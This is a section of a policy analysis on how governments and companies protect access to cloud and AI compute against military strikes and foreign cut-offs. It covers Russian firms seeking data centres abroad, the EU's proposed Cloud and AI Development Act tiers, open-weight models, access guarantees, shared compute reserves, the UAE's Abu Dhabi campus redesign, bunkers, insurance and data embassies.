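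Some Russian companies are now turning to data centres abroad, as Ukraine did. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* reports rising demand, above all in Kazakhstan, where some companies are moving services and others want only a backup. Udinmwen (2026), in *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers*, adds Belarus as a destination. In Russia, customers already occupy nearly 90% of cloud capacity, and Putin's decree lets the authorities requisition the reserved tenth at 24 hours' notice, so companies that need to move their work will find very little spare capacity there.

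Renting computing power in Kazakhstan brings back the risk of a cut-off, because the American rule of November 2026 also covers customers with a Russian parent. A Kazakh data centre needs a US licence to rent them more than the threshold amount of advanced American chips. The localisation law restricts what personal data a company can send to Kazakhstan.

Hosting services abroad can also expose a country to another country's war. When Ukraine hit Yandex, taxi and food-delivery apps failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, according to DIESL. Its analysis of internet records suggests that about 11% of public-sector domains in Tajikistan used Yandex for email in 2025.

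### A copy on each side of the border

One compromise is to keep one working copy at home and another abroad. Suppose that in any year a strike has a 20% chance of destroying the home copy, and a foreign government has a 5% chance of cutting off the copy abroad. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing both copies in the same year is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.

The two losses may well not be independent. A foreign government is most likely to cut off access when it wants something, such as a ceasefire, and it would have the most influence just after the home site was destroyed. If every cut-off came in a year when the home copy was also lost, the chance of losing both would be 5%, and the home copy would add no protection beyond the foreign one. A government in this position gains more from a third copy with a provider based in a different foreign state.

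### Clouds that Washington can still reach

American providers have responded to Europe's fear of being cut off by offering sovereign clouds, which are designed to keep a customer's data and daily operations under local control. AWS staffs its European Sovereign Cloud with EU residents and plans to move to EU citizens only. According to Chavez, Microsoft has promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European operations, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop service. Google offers a version that runs without any connection to outside networks, and a separate service through European partners such as the French company Thales.

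These arrangements help most against a sudden cut-off. If local staff run the machines and the software does not need to contact head office, nobody in America can close the account. But the American government can forbid the parent company to supply updates, repairs and support. The customer's service would then decline slowly, as computing capacity does in a country under a chip embargo, and the customer would have time to move.

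It is less certain how far customers can trust Microsoft's promises. Microsoft told the British parliament that the International Criminal Court had itself decided to disconnect its prosecutor's email. According to Chavez, Microsoft later corrected this testimony, after the press reported that the company had warned the court to cut him off or lose all service.

A European provider has no American parent company, so Washington cannot order it directly to close an account. But it may still use American chips and software, which the American government can restrict. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) notes that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including those for AI.

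European providers are also small. According to Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US*, their share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. *Cloud*, an article in a German digital magazine, cites a figure of 13% from a more recent European Parliament study. The three American hyperscalers have about 70%. Christakis warns that building a separate system for every country would duplicate costs and could weaken security, because isolated systems would miss out on the fixes that users worldwide quickly share with each other.

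### The EU's proposed rules

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US government's order on Anthropic's models. CADA would require public bodies to assess the risks of each service they buy and choose one of four levels of protection.

| Level | Main requirement | Share of state data the Commission expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and infrastructure in the EU | 70% |
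| 2 | No remote shutdown by a non-EU state | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, staff with European citizenship | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, free of foreign interference | 1% |

American companies can fairly easily meet Level 1, which does nothing to stop a cut-off. Level 2 addresses the danger directly. According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*, a foreign-controlled provider would have to guarantee continuity of service and take measures to avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. An American company probably could not fully promise this, because American law binds it whatever its contracts say. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* nevertheless says that companies with European sovereign clouds might qualify for Level 2 or even Level 3, depending on how the EU applies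 the rules. The Commission could also recognise particular foreign providers at Level 3.

Buyers could also stay with an American supplier by citing disproportionate costs, and Techzine reports that only 15 of the 120 points in a tender would exist purely to favour European companies. The Commission has gone further in its own purchasing, drawing up eight sovereignty criteria and awarding contracts in April 2026 to four consortia made up mostly of European providers.

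None of the four levels is law yet. On 11 November the two members of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal presented a draft report, which is not Parliament's final position. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) says the two members want common standards and accredited auditors, so that a provider cannot choose the country where a label is easiest to get. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate, and the target for adoption is late 2027.

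The proposal deals with cut-offs rather than strikes, but it partly avoids Russia's mistake. It would keep data within the EU's 27 member countries, so an Estonian ministry could meet the location rule by storing a copy in Portugal.

### Machines and models of one's own

Owning its chips lets a government keep computing after a foreign cloud provider cuts it off, but is a poor defence against a strike combined with a chip embargo. The chip supplier's home government still controls replacements and new purchases. A country under an embargo that loses its machines could wait years for new ones, as Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) warned in Russia's case.

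Large AI data centres are expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. The EU is asking companies to build several "gigafactories" with €20 billion of public and private money. Each would have about 100,000 chips, compared with about 550,000 in Colossus 2.

Running an existing model costs much less than competing to train the best one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a country between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars to run models for its government and essential services on machines it controls. It could use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. Adapting one to a national language costs less than $10 million.

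Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model that a government has downloaded and runs on its own machines, but the developer or the developer's government can withhold the next version. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a European country that uses them to guard against being cut off by Washington also depends on Beijing for improvements. In July 2026, Washington was also reported to be considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own lawful copies and the machines to run them, instead of relying on a website to keep offering the download.

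The open-weight fallback is weaker than the best closed models, at least for some work. In July 2026, British and American government testers had the open-weight model Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. A country that switched to Kimi K3 would keep most everyday services but might be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a better model.

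### Promises of access

A government can also ask the supplier's state to promise not to cut it off. The United Arab Emirates has such a promise for American chips, as long as it keeps to agreed security terms. American officials have called the promise "ironclad". In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

Chavez would extend this model to other partners through the American AI Exports Program, which supports sales of American AI abroad. Washington would list the few reasons it could cut off an ally, give the ally notice and a chance to fix the problem, and keep hospitals and other essential services running even in an emergency. Chavez wants Congress eventually to write these limits into law, because any president could revoke a promise and would still have the power to cut off access. Christakis would include more countries and add common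 rules for sanctions that affect digital services, since the EU can also cause cut-offs.

A government that promises not to cut off a partner's access to compute can still do so. Breaking a public commitment would damage its reputation, which gives the partner some protection, but experience with satellite navigation suggests that allies will not rely on this alone. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, even though the United States had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as evidence that such assurances are never fully credible.

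A conditional promise can even increase the supplier's power. The UAE has a stronger reason to meet American terms because it can expect to keep receiving chips if it complies.

### A shared reserve

After the oil embargo of 1973, industrial countries set up the International Energy Agency, whose members hold emergency stocks and act together when supplies fail. An article in Just Security calls for similar agreements for AI, under which friendly states would guarantee each other access. CADA contains a modest version, a "EuroCloud Federation" through which member states could pool unused capacity.

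A reserve of compute, unlike a stock of oil, has to consist of machines that are idle or doing work that can wait. Idle machines waste money, so work that can wait is more promising. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) classifies large batches of data analysis as easy to postpone or move. Members could run such jobs on the reserve in normal times and stop them in an emergency.

Suppose ten countries each use 100 units of compute, 10 of them for work that can wait. If a strike destroys 60 units in one country, the other nine can offer up to 90. But if each of the ten rents 60 units from American companies and the US government cuts them all off, they lose a total of 600 units and can free at most 100. A shared reserve therefore protects much better against a strike on one member than against a cut-off that affects all of them. To help during a cut-off, the reserve would also have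 to run on machines outside that government's control, and members would need copies of their data there beforehand.

| Protection | Switch that stays in foreign hands | Effect on the danger from strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud run by a US company | Updates, support and new hardware, under American law | None unless copies are far apart |
| European provider | American chips and software | The same |
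| Owned chips | Replacements and new purchases | Greater if all are in one place |
| Open-weight model | The next version, and chips to run it | Lower, since many sites can hold a copy |
| Access guarantee | The whole service, if the guarantor breaks its word | None |
| Shared reserve | Other members' machines, and their suppliers | Lower if members are far apart |

### Spreading the work out

The cheapest defence against strikes is to keep another copy of the data in a distant region. This worked for most AWS customers in the Gulf and for the Yandex customers who used Yandex's backup tools. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* recommends that customers also keep backups outside their provider's cloud, which also helps if the provider cuts them off. A stored copy costs far less than a second set of running machines, but a customer with only a copy must find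 machines after the strike, when many others are also looking.

Ordinary cloud services are fairly easy to spread across cities, because a bank's payment system and a shop's website have little to do with each other. Training an AI model is harder to spread out. Thousands of chips each do part of a calculation, then exchange results before the next step, so a slow connection delays them all. Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work for this reason.

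Suppose a developer splits a training run between two cities, and the sites have to exchange 2 terabytes of results after every step. The exchange takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit a second. If the chips compute each step in 10 seconds and then wait for the exchange, each step takes 26 seconds instead of 10. The developer can pay for faster links, which is expensive, or let the sites exchange results less often, which can make training less efficient.

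Spreading data centres across more sites also means building more infrastructure, because each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE planned a five-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, which at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. In September 2026, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cited six people familiar with the matter who said officials were revising the plan. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country.

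The first phase, the $30 billion, one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, is expected to continue at the original site with some added protection. For the rest, officials were considering building underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes air defences, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review to meet the security standards expected of infrastructure on this scale. The company neither confirmed nor denied that it would disperse the later phases, so its reply does not contradict the report. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

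The UAE might lose less training capacity than expected if it dispersed its data centres. On Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a one-gigawatt site could power roughly 550,000 to 770,000 chips, at least as many as Colossus 2 has. Five such sites in different parts of the country could each train a very large model, but they would struggle to train one model together, and each would still be a large and valuable target.

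In November the UAE government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said data centres must be "secured as sovereign assets from the first design drawing". Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reports that he wants the protection to extend to electricity, cables and suppliers with remote access. Remote access creates a risk of being cut off, because a supplier that can repair a system from abroad may also be able to stop it.

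### Bunkers and air defence

Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. These sites suit records and ordinary servers better than the largest AI clusters, which give off far more heat. Governments can rarely move an existing data centre underground quickly, so building underground mostly protects new ones.

Air defence can protect existing buildings, but it is also needed elsewhere. Moscow's three rings of air defence also have to protect factories, power stations and military sites, and Feoktistov reports that Ukrainian drones have got through them. The Russian blogger Art Jockey thinks drones will reach any data centre that Ukraine is determined to hit, if not on the first attempt then on the second or third.

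Russia makes data-centre owners partly responsible for defending their sites from drones. According to Feoktistov, the state can seize a company's business if it fails to protect them, and DIESL cites reports that operators are buying anti-drone equipment. The threat of seizure may encourage companies to spend more on defence, but a private company cannot organise the air defence of a whole region.

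### Insurance

Insurance pays for some of the damage but does not prevent it, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that no cloud provider in the Gulf can reasonably assure its customers that the disruption will not happen again. Insurance there has cost more since the strikes. If the owners of the Abu Dhabi campus insured the full value of its $30 billion first phase, each percentage point added to the annual premium rate would cost them $300 million a year.

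An insurance payout lets a data centre's owner rebuild, but it cannot restore a customer's accounts if the only copy was stored there. The customer may not receive any of the money, especially if the provider's contract excludes military damage, as Yandex's now does. High premiums can still reduce the danger by giving companies a reason to build somewhere safer.

### Data embassies

A data embassy stores one state's data in another country, under an agreement that leaves the first state in legal control. It is meant to protect the data by keeping it far from home, while reducing the risk of interference by the host country. In February 2025 France and the UAE signed a framework for "virtual data embassies" in both countries, along with a one-gigawatt AI data centre in France and joint investment of up to $50 billion, according to Just Security.

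Such an agreement can forbid the host from reading or seizing the data, but the host still controls the site and its electricity. If the data is in a commercial cloud, the provider and its home state also keep their usual powers. DIESL therefore says that a government needs allies it can trust to place data abroad.

Emirati data would also be better protected from strikes than French data. To destroy Emirati data in France, Iran would have to attack a nuclear-armed country far from the Gulf, while French data in the UAE would be within range of the drones that hit AWS.
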